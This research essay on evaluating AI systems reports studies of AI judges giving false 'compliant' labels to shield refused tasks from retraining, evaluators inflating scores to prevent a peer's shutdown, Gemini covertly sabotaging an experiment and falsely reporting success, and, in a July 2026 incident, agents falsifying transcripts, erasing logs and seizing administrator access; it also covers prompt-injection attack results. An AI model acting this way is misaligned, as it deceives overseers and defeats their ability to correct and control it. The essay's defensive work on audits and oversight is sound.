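*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of judges protecting another model's behaviour. The judges were given 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to help with surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI models. They only had to decide whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

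In one version, the prompt warned that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train future models not to behave that way. Mythos Preview then gave the false label "compliant" in 86% of its answers, and four other Claude judges did so in 62% to 83% of theirs. When the researchers reversed the warning, so that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used to train against the behaviour, the rate of false labels fell from 86% to 17% for Mythos Preview and from 74% to 3% for Opus 4.8. The transcripts were the same, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. In their written reasoning, some judges acknowledged the refusal and then objected that an honest label would train future models not to refuse.

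Mythos Preview thus gave false labels in most of these cases, although Claude's name had barely affected an earlier version's judgments in Anthropic's test. A judge can be unaffected by who wrote a transcript and still be influenced by the expected consequences of its verdict.

These judges may have been defending the behaviour itself, whichever model it came from. Every target was Sonnet 4.6, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have defended it in a GPT model. Either way, models in the same family could fail together because they share values. Lynch and colleagues warn that an agent could sabotage work it objects to and a judge with the same objection could fail to report it.

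An outside judge might help. In the same test, judges from four other developers gave false labels only 1% to 14% of the time. But the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models often defend, and did not search as hard for topics where the other judges might be just as unreliable.

Better instructions also reduced false labels. With a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's rate of false labels fell from 86% to 7%, mostly because it declined to give a label. This is much safer because staff can see that a verdict is missing. When the researchers kept the original definition but added an explicit option to decline, the Claude judges used it most of the time, though they still gave false labels in 4% to 27% of cases.

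Leaving out the warning about training lowered Mythos Preview's rate to 28%. The false labels the researchers examined in this version usually came from loopholes in the definition, for example when a judge treated a refusal as obedience to some higher rule.

Red-team models can also mislabel the behaviour they test. Lynch and colleagues asked the model running a Petri audit to label the target's behaviour at the end, and told it that a "non-compliant" label would lead to retraining. Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs and Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, while GPT-5.4 always gave the right one. When the consequence was reversed, none of the three gave a wrong label.

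### Inflated scores for a model facing shutdown

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues studied what happens when an honest score would get another model shut down. An AI agent at a fictional company evaluates a second agent, its peer. The company shuts down any agent that scores below a threshold, and the researchers chose work by the peer that deserved a failing score. The evaluator also has a record of its past dealings with the peer, which were friendly, mixed or hostile.

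The researchers measured score inflation as how often the evaluator passed the peer when the policy threatened shutdown, minus how often it did so when the policy didn't mention shutdown. If the evaluator passed the peer in 40% of runs with the threat and 10% without it, the inflation would be 30 percentage points. They subtracted the second rate because some undeserved passes are ordinary marking errors.

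The study covered eight models from six families: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1, GPT 5.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. All eight protected peers in some way, including by giving misleading evaluations or interfering with the shutdown. The highest rate was 99%, with a cooperative peer, but that is across all types of protective behaviour, so it shouldn't be read as a rate of score inflation.

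*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong in 2026, confirmed the general pattern in five of the models, but the rates were less stable. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original figures by more than 20 points, and the original researchers also got different results when they reran that model with their own unchanged set-up. More reasoning raised the rates in some models and lowered them in others.

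By default, the evaluator and its peer had the same family name, such as Gemini Agent 1 and Gemini Agent 2, so these results can't show whether family mattered. A direct test would keep the history the same and change only the peer's name. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same group, sets up this comparison with peers named after Claude, Gemini, Llama and a made-up model. The replication instead replaced the peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models in that test protected the human about as much as the AI agent, so loyalty to their own family is unlikely to be the main explanation.

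The scenarios can be criticised as contrived. The evaluator learns that it has a friendly history with the peer, that the peer is about to fail and that failure means shutdown, and it may take these details as a hint about how it is expected to act. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on the study, told Fortune that the prompts did not mention protecting peers, but a model could still take the hint. The follow-up partly answers this objection by reproducing protective behaviour in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two programs that developers use for real work, though it did not test score inflation there.

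The experiments are therefore better evidence that models can inflate scores than of how often they do so in real audits. A judge doesn't need to know its history with the target or what score would trigger a shutdown, so a developer can withhold both. A capable judge might still guess that a very bad score would count against the target.

### Secret sabotage of safety research

An evaluator can also let a target pass by deliberately doing its own work badly. Lynch and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated safety project at Google DeepMind, where Gemini 3.1 Pro had to run an experiment on another model after objecting to it on ethical grounds. Gemini secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of those runs, it reported that the experiment had succeeded and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in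 one of 20 runs. The other ten models never interfered secretly, but all of them sometimes blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team. The researchers had refined the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini, so the rates aren't a fair basis for ranking the models.

Building and running safety tests is safety research too. If a red-team model had doubts about provoking another model to misbehave and quietly wrote weaker scenarios, the target would pass more easily and staff would see only a clean result. The red-team model might do this to targets from every developer, in which case tests for family preference would not reveal it. Gemini's behaviour is a reason to check red-team models and judges for the same problem, but it doesn't prove they have it, because Gemini was running a simulated training job rather than testing another model's safety.

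To check for this bias, a developer could plant known failures in a set of transcripts and count how many the evaluator finds, then repeat the test with the same transcripts but describe the work as ordinary quality control. A gap between the two counts would suggest that the evaluator was holding back, whereas failures it missed both times would suggest a lack of ability or a blind spot. The planted cases would have to look like real work. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can tell when someone is evaluating it, and the outside tester Apollo Research concluded that this made its tests of the model much less useful.

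## Changing the red-team models over time

If a red-team model never generates a certain situation, none of its tests will cover it, and a reluctant model may leave the situation out on purpose. A developer can limit the damage by rotation, which means replacing the red-team model from time to time.

Three red-team models used together cover more situations than one, but if the same three stay in place for years, the developer never learns about the situations that all three overlook. Rotating in new models can expose those situations, but with rotation alone, each release may be tested by only one model. A developer can combine the two approaches by using two red-team models and replacing one of them at each release.

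### How a tester wears out

Suppose the red-team model in the vaccine test always uses an error message to show that the temperature log is missing. The target fakes the record, the developer trains it on such cases, and it learns to stop when it sees an error. The target now passes, but it might still fake the record if a log opened normally and belonged to a different shipment. This red-team model never tries that case, so the developer would probably need a different one to discover that the target has only learned to pass the first one's tests.

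Attacks also become less informative as models change. One of Anthropic's tests covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that an AI agent reading it will follow them. For its September 2026 card, Anthropic took attacks developed against Opus 4.7 and tried them on newer models. They succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1. But 20 of those successes were against Opus 4.8, which takes over when a safeguard blocks Fable 5.1 and did so in 11% of attempts. The attacks therefore succeeded in roughly 17% of the attempts that Opus 4.8 took over and in under 1% of those that Fable 5.1 handled alone. Tests with old attacks can't show whether Fable 5.1 is harder to fool or the attacks simply suit Opus 4.7 and its close relative, Opus 4.8.

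Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. For some earlier models, it ran a bug bounty in which people attacked the latest model directly, but in July it was still setting one up for Opus 5.

Keeping the same tester can also make its gaps permanent. Most sessions in Anthropic's behavioural audit are in English. If a fault appeared only in Portuguese, a tester that used only English would miss it at every release, and the steady scores would look reassuring. A new tester that used Portuguese might find it, but the developer would have to run that tester on older models to learn whether they had the same fault.

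### When the same tests guide training and decide release

A test result means less if the developer used the same test to choose the model. Suppose a developer has five training snapshots, each of which fakes a temperature check in 1% of runs. Each snapshot has about a 37% chance of passing a 100-run test without faking a check. If the developer tests them in turn and releases the first that passes, it has about a 90% chance of finding one. The chosen snapshot would still have only a 37% chance of passing a fresh set of 100 runs. Fresh runs are enough to correct for luck, but if the target has learned during training what this tester looks for, the developer needs a different tester.

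This problem came up in a public exchange over Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4. A critic argued that Anthropic had run the same tests on many snapshots, used the results to guide training and apparently stopped once enough tests passed. The released model would then be certain to pass, even if it had recognised the tests and behaved well to get released, or had in effect memorised the tested situations and misbehaved elsewhere. The critic also pointed out that Apollo Research had tested an early snapshot and advised against releasing it, but had not tested the final one.

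A co-author of the card replied that this misdescribed the process. The assessment relied mostly on adaptive methods, such as automated searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and Anthropic had not made targeted fixes for some bad behaviour. When Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in a test, for example, the company didn't understand why, and it thought training on near-copies of the test would be too narrow a fix.

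The co-author conceded, though, that a developer that trains until its best red-teaming methods find nothing runs into the same problem later. The co-author added that Anthropic hadn't pushed very hard in that direction with Claude 4. The general point seems right. An adaptive red-team model takes longer to exhaust than a fixed list of tests, but its attacks also follow patterns that a target can learn.

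The critic wanted Anthropic to hold some tests back and run them only on the final snapshot, but admitted that a developer whose model fails such a test will try to fix the fault, so the test ends up guiding training. Rotating the red-team models partly solves this problem. The developer can reserve a new red-team model for the final check, move it to routine testing once its findings have influenced training, and reserve another for next time. How often the developer can do this depends on the supply of good testers.

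### How Anthropic's testers have changed

Anthropic also audited Opus 5 in July 2026, between the May and September audits. The investigators were a helpful-only Opus 4.8 and a model that Anthropic calls only "Mythos", and the judge was Mythos 5. The helpful-only investigator changed at every audit, from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.

These changes look more like upgrades to the newest model than planned rotation. Anthropic's descriptions of the audits give no schedule for them, and each new helpful-only investigator was a more recent Claude model. An upgrade gives the target a new and probably more capable tester, but not one deliberately chosen to behave differently from the last.

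The scenarios changed as well. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of Anthropic's method, gives about 1,150 scenarios for the spring of 2026, and the number grew to about 1,600 by July and 2,100 by September. In July, 163 scenarios continued real sessions that offered good opportunities to undermine Anthropic, up from 23 in May. New scenarios can expose a gap even when the tester stays the same, particularly if people write them.

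Anthropic also appears to have retested older models. The September charts compare Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5 and other earlier models, using about 4,100 sessions for each. The July audit used about 3,200 per model, so the company can't just have copied the old scores. Retesting keeps the comparison between models fair. Checking the new results for faults that earlier audits didn't find could also show how much the previous testers missed.

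### A new attacker on the same scenarios

The clearest published evidence of what a new tester can find comes from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker for prompt injection. Gray Swan trained one version against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it unchanged on newer models. It later trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks. In the September card, Anthropic reported results from both versions on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The table shows the results with the models' reasoning on and without Anthropic's extra prompt-injection filters.

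| Target | Older attacker: successful attempts | Older attacker: scenarios broken | New attacker: successful attempts | New attacker: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |

Sonnet 5 gives the cleanest comparison because it answered all of the older attacker's requests itself, while Opus 4.8 answered many of those sent to the other three models. The new attacker succeeded in at least 29 scenarios where the older one had failed 200 times in a row. The older results alone would have made Sonnet 5 look almost immune.

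The ranking also changed. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much less safe against the new one. Part of this change comes from Opus 4.8 answering in their place, so the results reflect the complete products more than the two models.

These results don't show that a different attacker of equal strength would also have found new failures, because Gray Swan changed the attacker's strength and variety together. They also don't show whether training against one attacker protects against others, since Anthropic doesn't say that it trained these models on Shade's attacks. Research by Nasr and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, comes closer to answering this second question. They attacked 12 published defences, some of which relied on training models to resist known attacks. Attackers' originally reported success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but by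 adapting their attacks to each one, Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

### Estimating what both testers missed

Two testers can also help a developer estimate how many failures neither has found. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, put them back, and later catch more. If two-thirds of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about two-thirds of the fish in the lake.

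Suppose one red-team model finds 40 failures in a target and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The first found 20 of the second's 30, or two-thirds, so its 40 should be about two-thirds of the total. In general, the estimate is

(failures found by the first × failures found by the second) / failures found by both

Here that gives 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the two models found 50 different failures, which leaves about 10 unfound.

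The estimate assumes that the testers find failures independently. Suppose the target has another 40 failures that appear only in Portuguese, and neither tester writes in Portuguese. They still find 40 and 30 failures, with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 60. But the true total is 100, and 50 failures remain unfound.

For any error correlation φ between the two testers, the formula for joint misses gives the total that fits these counts. The testers' finds have the same correlation as their misses, so φ applies to both.

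| Error correlation φ | Total failures | Unfound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.26 | 80 | 30 |
| 0.36 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.39 | about 112 | about 62 |
| 0.49 | 200 | 150 |

If φ is 0.39, the average that Kohli measured between AI judges, the testers would have left about six times as many failures unfound as the simple estimate suggests. Red-team models may correlate more or less than those judges did. As φ approaches 0.58, the total grows without limit, so the counts alone can't rule out a very large number of hidden failures. Testers that specialise in different things overlap less than chance predicts, which makes the simple estimate too high.

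Rotation lets a developer check the estimate. If the target really had 60 failures and the first two testers found 50, about 83% of what a new, independent tester finds should already be on the list. If the new tester finds 25 failures and only 10 are on the list, the 50 known failures would be about 40% of the total, which suggests 125 failures rather than 60. A new tester from the same family might not reveal this, because it might not write in Portuguese either.

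Anthropic's audits already produce much of the data for such an estimate, since two investigators run the same conversation scenarios with the same target. The September charts average their results. Counting the scenarios in which each investigator found a failure, and those in which both did, would give a better indication of what both missed.

The method requires someone to decide when two transcripts show the same failure. Fifty faked temperature checks could count as one failure or as fifty, and the choice changes the estimate. The testers must also examine the same version of the target, because the second tester can't find a fault that the developer fixed after the first test. False alarms raise the estimate, because two testers will rarely report the same one, so false alarms add to each tester's count without adding much to the overlap.

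### New testers upset old scores and judges

A developer that changes its tester can no longer compare new scores directly with old ones. Even smaller changes make scores harder to compare. Shade's attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in the July card and 2.68% in the September card, though the attacker was apparently the same. The September figure included answers from Opus 4.8, which handled many of the requests in place of Opus 5. The rate for Sonnet 5, which never handed requests to another model, stayed at about 0.3%.

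The solution is to run the new test on the old models, which takes time and computing power. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did this when it examined Opus 5. In one test, models had to tell real sessions from artificial copies, and the Institute had written new prompts that raised every model's score. In results that Anthropic published, Opus 5 was right 95% of the time and Opus 4.7 72%. Because the Institute had rerun the test on the older models, the gap reflects the models and not the new prompts. The test-awareness figures that cheema quotes rise from 32% for Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2, but they are comparable only if the same investigator and judge produced both.

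A judge that worked well with the old red-team model can also be less accurate with a new one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four judges on 6,642 human-labelled responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. (One passage gives 6,442, but the paper's separate counts add up to 6,642.) A judge's accuracy depended on the combination of attack and target. For example, when harmful requests were sent unaltered, one judge was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Half of the responses in this comparison were harmful, so guessing would have scored 50%.

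The judges also tended to fail together. At least three of the four judges were each right no more than 30% of the time on responses that the other three all got wrong, compared with more than 50% overall. Adding judges would not, therefore, make up for a change of attacker that confused one of them.

The study's title overstates how bad judges are in general. People labeled only responses that another AI judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. They rated only about 22% of these flagged responses harmful. This shows how misleading a judge's flags can be during an attack, but it can't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed.

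Some attacks benefit from the judge's errors even though nobody designed them to. An attack called Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at one request and counts as successful if the judge flags any response, so each attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. A developer that switched to such an attack without this correction might wrongly conclude that its target model had become much less safe.

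The opposite error, scoring answers as safer than they are, is more dangerous. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 judges pairs of responses that were identical except that one began with an apology. GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic one safer, while Command R tended to choose the other. When the judges compared responses from two different models, adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by more than 2 percentage points for nine of the 11 judges. If a new red-team model drew out answers that apologised and then complied, many judges would probably score them as safer than they were. Judges that agreed more with human labels weren't reliably less affected, and using panels of judges reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

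A developer should therefore check its judge against human labels on transcripts from the new red-team model whenever it changes that model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also suggests keeping only the kinds of request that judges handle well. Limiting the test to the 41 easiest raised average accuracy to 70%, but a developer that did this would stop testing for the harms its judges are most likely to miss.

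### Rotation in accounting

Company auditors face a similar problem, and lawmakers have tried two kinds of rotation. In the United States, the partner who leads a public company's audit must step down from it after five years, but the company can keep the same audit firm. The European Union generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change firms after ten years, although member states can allow longer. Replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 is more like changing the partner, because both models come from the same developer and learned from much of the same material.

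The evidence that changing firms improves audits is weak. Carcello and Nagy found that, among American companies, fraudulent accounts were more likely in an audit firm's first three years with a client, and found no sign that long relationships made fraud more likely. Companies with something to hide may change auditors more often, which could explain part of this. But Cameran and colleagues found a similar pattern in Italy, where the law has long required listed companies to change audit firms. The quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later.

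New auditors do worse partly because they don't yet know the client. This should be a much smaller problem for a new red-team model, which can read its predecessor's notes in seconds. But those notes could also pass on the predecessor's habits. A developer can avoid this by having the new model test first without the notes, then again with them.

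## Records and judgements kept by people alone

Even if a developer changes its testers with every release, their findings are useful only if they are recorded accurately. AI models now write and summarise much of the record. A human-only audit trail consists of records and judgements that people make and keep without AI writing, filtering or altering them.

### Logs, judgements and decisions

The term can refer to protected logs, unaided judgements or a record of decisions, and a developer can have one without the others.

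A protected log is one that no model can alter. In the vaccine test, it would show that the target tried to open the temperature log, got an error and released the shipment anyway. Ordinary software, not a person, writes the protected log on a separate computer that allows new entries but blocks changes to old ones. The software can also give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous code. Changing one word in an entry would change its code and every later one, so staff who have kept a copy of the latest code can tell whether anyone has edited the log.

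An unaided judgement is one a person makes from the full transcript before seeing any model's summary or score. In the vaccine test, that person would compare the note "temperature log verified" with the error message and write down a verdict.

A decision record shows who approved a release, when, and on what evidence. If customers later discovered that the agent had faked checks, the developer could look up whether the approver had read transcripts, read a summary, or seen only the final count.

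### A standard from voting machines

In 2006 the cryptographer Ron Rivest and John Wack, a researcher at the US standards agency NIST, proposed a precise version of this idea for elections. They said voting systems should be software-independent, meaning that an undetected change or error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the result.

A voting system can meet the definition even if its software has errors. Suppose voters mark paper ballots and a scanner with a hidden bug moves 500 votes from one candidate to another. The ballots haven't changed, so officials can discover the error by counting some of them by hand. A touchscreen machine that keeps only an electronic total doesn't meet the definition even if its software is perfect, because nobody could detect a software error that changed the total.

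For safety testing, the standard would be that no undetected fault in a model or program, whether a bug or deliberate tampering, can cause an undetectable change in the verdict. Adding a second AI judge doesn't meet this standard, because both judges could pass the same faked temperature check. A protected log makes the error detectable, and people will detect it if they read enough of the log.

The comparison with voting has limits. A transcript can be longer than many novels combined, while a ballot takes seconds to read. Voters can check their ballots before handing them in, but no person was present to confirm what the agent did. Transcripts also cover only the situations that someone thought to test, whereas ballots cover the whole election.

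### When a model debugs its own tests

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer didn't intend, could influence the system built to measure it. It also warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

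Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It argued that its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. In a separate report on sabotage risks, which METR (2026) reviewed, the company claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from Anthropic's assessment.

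The argument from lack of evidence is partly circular, because some of the tests that found nothing ran on infrastructure that Opus 4.6 had helped to repair. But Anthropic also drew on tests by outsiders and on its staff's everyday use of the model, and one corrupted script would not have undermined all of this evidence. Its conclusion about deliberate sabotage therefore seems reasonable for this model.

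The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes by a model with no hidden goal, though. Suppose the scoring script crashes whenever a tool returns an error, and the model fixes it by skipping those runs. A missing temperature log causes such an error, so every run without one disappears from the results, and the rate of faked checks falls to zero. Staff could catch the mistake by scoring a few dozen raw transcripts by hand and comparing their count with the script's.

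Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the company found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing that model. Anthropic did not think these errors posed significant safety risks at the model's level of capability, but it said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

### False records in the July 2026 incident

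A case at OpenAI in July 2026 shows what can happen to records when models under test try to raise their scores. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

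METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mostly covers the week from 7 to 13 July. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify those transcripts. They developed a method that made a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found such false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All of these were small, obvious tests of the method. The true number is probably higher, since the AI classifier that searched for them missed some cases.

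Some agents also tried to erase records of what they had done. They altered copies of the logs they could reach, but METR did not see any of them change the original transcripts during that week.

The two kinds of tampering need different defences. A log that can't be edited later would stop an agent from erasing records of what it did, but it would still contain any entry that was false when written. To prevent false entries, the developer has to record each command where it takes effect, outside the part of the system the agent can control. In this case, the transcripts did show the steps the agents took to set up the deception.

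OpenAI reports that on 19 July the agents gained administrator control over part of its research infrastructure. In a separate test that day, agents running on another unreleased model found a signing key left over from the earlier activity and used it to give themselves administrator access to the server that hosted the message board. METR did not investigate these events, but they affected its evidence because OpenAI copied the message board for METR after agents had gained enough access to edit it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents made any important changes, but it couldn't rule this out. Daily copies stored elsewhere would have allowed a direct comparison.

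METR also had to rely heavily on AI to read the evidence. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One of its agents missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code with an innocent description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

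METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, but it wasn't confident it would have noticed. It also said the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Many of the 1,300 transcripts contained several million tokens, the units of text that models process. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours for a million tokens. Even if each transcript had contained only that much, one person reading full time would have needed more than 30 years to finish them.

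People at OpenAI had seen some of the warning signs before the incident, so better logs alone would not have prevented it. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in the hacking tests, and the people on call advised that the tests didn't need to stop. In early July, the company found that agents had taken over the server they were using and shut it down, but the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't realise how important the message board was. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents created a new message board the next day. Whoever approved the restart might have chosen differently if they had been given a decision record that included the May and June findings.

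### How many transcripts people need to read

People can't read everything, but a random sample can limit how common a failure might be. Suppose a fraction p of all transcripts contain a failure. The chance that n randomly chosen transcripts contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If this chance is below 5%, a developer that finds no failures can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than p. For small p, this upper limit is close to 3/n. The table is based on an assumed five minutes of reading per transcript.

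| Transcripts read, with no failures found | Highest likely failure rate | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 2,500 hours |

One person could therefore rule out a failure rate above 1% in less than a week, but ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take more than a year. Even 1 in 10,000 may be too high, since a model that handles a million shipments a year would fake 100 checks at that rate. If the 300 transcripts contained one failure, the limit would rise from 1% to about 1.6%.

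These figures assume that readers recognise every failure they see. If they catch only 80%, a clean sample of 300 rules out rates above about 1.25% instead of 1%. The sample also has to be random. If a model selects the transcripts people see, it may leave out failures it doesn't detect, and the arithmetic no longer applies.

### Why people should read transcripts that every judge passed

To save time, a developer might have two AI judges read every transcript and send people only those on which the judges disagree. This is a good way to find mistakes that only one judge makes, but it hides the mistakes they share. The table shows what happens to 1,000 real failures when each judge misses 10% of them.

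| Error correlation φ | Failures the judges disagree on | Failures both judges pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 110 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 36 | 82 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |

As the judges become more alike, people have fewer disagreements to review and more failures get through. A developer that replaced an outside judge with one from the target's model family might see disagreements fall and conclude that its judges had improved.

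Sending people the cases where a judge is unsure has a similar weakness. Kohli describes a method by Jung and colleagues that does this and gives mathematical guarantees about how often the judge's remaining verdicts will match people's. Such guarantees depend on checking the judge against human labels. Without that check, a judge that confidently accepts tidy closing notes would never send one to a person.

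People therefore also need to read a random sample of the transcripts that every judge passed. When Kohli's nine judges classified sentence pairs, 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. The sample may have to be large. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts contain real failures, and two judges' errors have a φ of 0.39. If both judges pass 95,000 transcripts, 45 of these contain failures. Reading 300 of them at random gives about a 13% chance of finding a failure, and a 95% chance would require reading about 6,300.

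A simple filter can reduce the number of transcripts people need to read. Suppose a script that searches for error messages finds that 2,000 of the 95,000 passed transcripts contain a failed attempt to open a temperature log, and that 40 of the 45 hidden failures are among them. Reading 150 of those 2,000 would give about a 95% chance of finding a failure. The script doesn't interpret the closing note, so a convincing note can't mislead it. But the filter depends on someone guessing that error messages matter, so people should still read some of the other 93,000.

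### How many human labels a judge can save

AI judges can also reduce the number of human labels a developer needs to measure a failure rate. The judge scores every transcript, people label a random sample, and the developer uses the differences between the judge's scores and the human labels to correct the judge's overall figure. If the judge is accurate, the corrections are small and a modest sample is enough.

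Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2025 that this saving has a limit. In Kohli's summary, if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a target answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. The judge would also get 100 wrong, and it marks each of the target's answers by comparing it with its own. If the two models never make the same mistake, the judge flags 200 answers, but 100 of these are correct answers that the judge got wrong itself. Its marks are therefore a poor guide to how many errors the target made.

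This method saves at most a fraction r² of the human labels, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For the judge above, r² is about 0.49. If the target and judge instead get 50 of the same questions wrong, the judge flags only 100 answers, half of them wrongly, and misses 50 real errors. These shared errors lower r² to about 0.24, which cuts the maximum saving from almost half of the labels to about a quarter.

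This limit matters for safety testing because developers often use an older model to judge a newer one. It wouldn't apply to a judge whose better evidence, such as a protected log or the right answer, makes it more accurate than the model it judges. Judges are also still useful for finding examples of failures, because the proof concerns only how many labels people need to estimate a rate.

### The limits of human reviewers

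People make mistakes too, partly because the work is repetitive. If 1% of transcripts contain a failure, a person who reads 300 will see about 297 clean ones and may start skimming. As with AI evaluators, a developer can measure how often readers miss failures by planting known ones. If readers find 40 out of 50, their catch rate is about 80%, and the developer can adjust its estimates accordingly.

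Reviewers may also defer to an AI summary, as METR's investigators had to. A person who has just read a reassuring summary may read the transcript less carefully. Reviewers can instead record their own verdict before reading the summary. The developer can then count how often reviewers change their verdicts, and in which direction.

Labels attributed to people may have been produced by a model. Robinson (2026), in *The graders who used AI, the mathematicians called in to double-check*, reports that OpenAI fired graders for using AI. If graders paste transcripts into the same model that serves as the judge, their labels will repeat its errors, and the judge will seem more accurate than it is.

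People can also share blind spots with each other and with the models. If the raters whose preference for tidy closing notes shaped the target also review its transcripts, they may make the same mistake as the AI judge. A reviewer who handles vaccine shipments for a living would probably help more than another rater with the same training. The guidelines could also require reviewers to check every closing note against the log.

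### What developers document

Developers publish some details of human review, mostly about particular steps. Anthropic, for example, describes how it chose the level of safeguards for Opus 4.6. Specialist teams wrote a report on the model's dangerous capabilities, and a separate internal team criticised it. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision. Anthropic's account identifies who decided and broadly what they read, as a decision record should. But the specialists' report drew partly on test results, and Opus 4.6 had helped to debug the evaluation infrastructure.

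Anthropic relied more directly on human judgement to assess whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. The model had roughly reached the limits of the automated tests meant to rule this out, so the company mainly used its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, although some thought it might with sufficiently powerful ones. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with up to about 17% of staff disagreeing. The respondents also worked for the same company and may have based their opinions on similar tasks.

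For Mythos Preview, Anthropic scored the training tasks on whether they might encourage the model to seek power. No task scored highly, and people who reviewed the highest-scoring ones found nothing worrying. As with flagged transcripts, this review would miss a dangerous task that scored near the bottom. Reviewing a random sample of low-scoring tasks would test for such misses.

Anthropic lets some people compare its public account with the fuller record. It removed parts of the Mythos Preview report before publication, but let its technical staff and an internal Stress-Testing Team read the complete text and planned to share it with some outside reviewers. It asks these reviewers whether the removals were appropriate. This helps prevent misleading removals, but it doesn't test whether the complete text is accurate.

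### Proposals for internal audit

Banks and large listed companies employ people to check whether their internal controls work. These internal auditors report directly to the board, so the managers whose work they examine can't easily suppress the findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI developers could do the same.

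Audits can be done at three levels. A model-level audit might check whether a test for dangerous capabilities reflects how the model really behaves. A system-level audit checks the technical controls around the model, including whether logs capture what they should. A governance-level audit looks at who can approve or delay a release and whether serious concerns reach them. Auditors checking the logs might have found that OpenAI's agents could falsify transcripts, and if they had also examined governance, they might have learned that warnings about the message board weren't reaching senior staff.

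Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team led by an internal chief auditor, with outside specialists where needed. Employees can more easily see sensitive code and model weights, while outside specialists add expertise and credibility. Giving auditors more access makes their conclusions more reliable but increases the risk of leaks. They suggest giving different auditors different levels of access, or having them examine the most sensitive material in a secure room.

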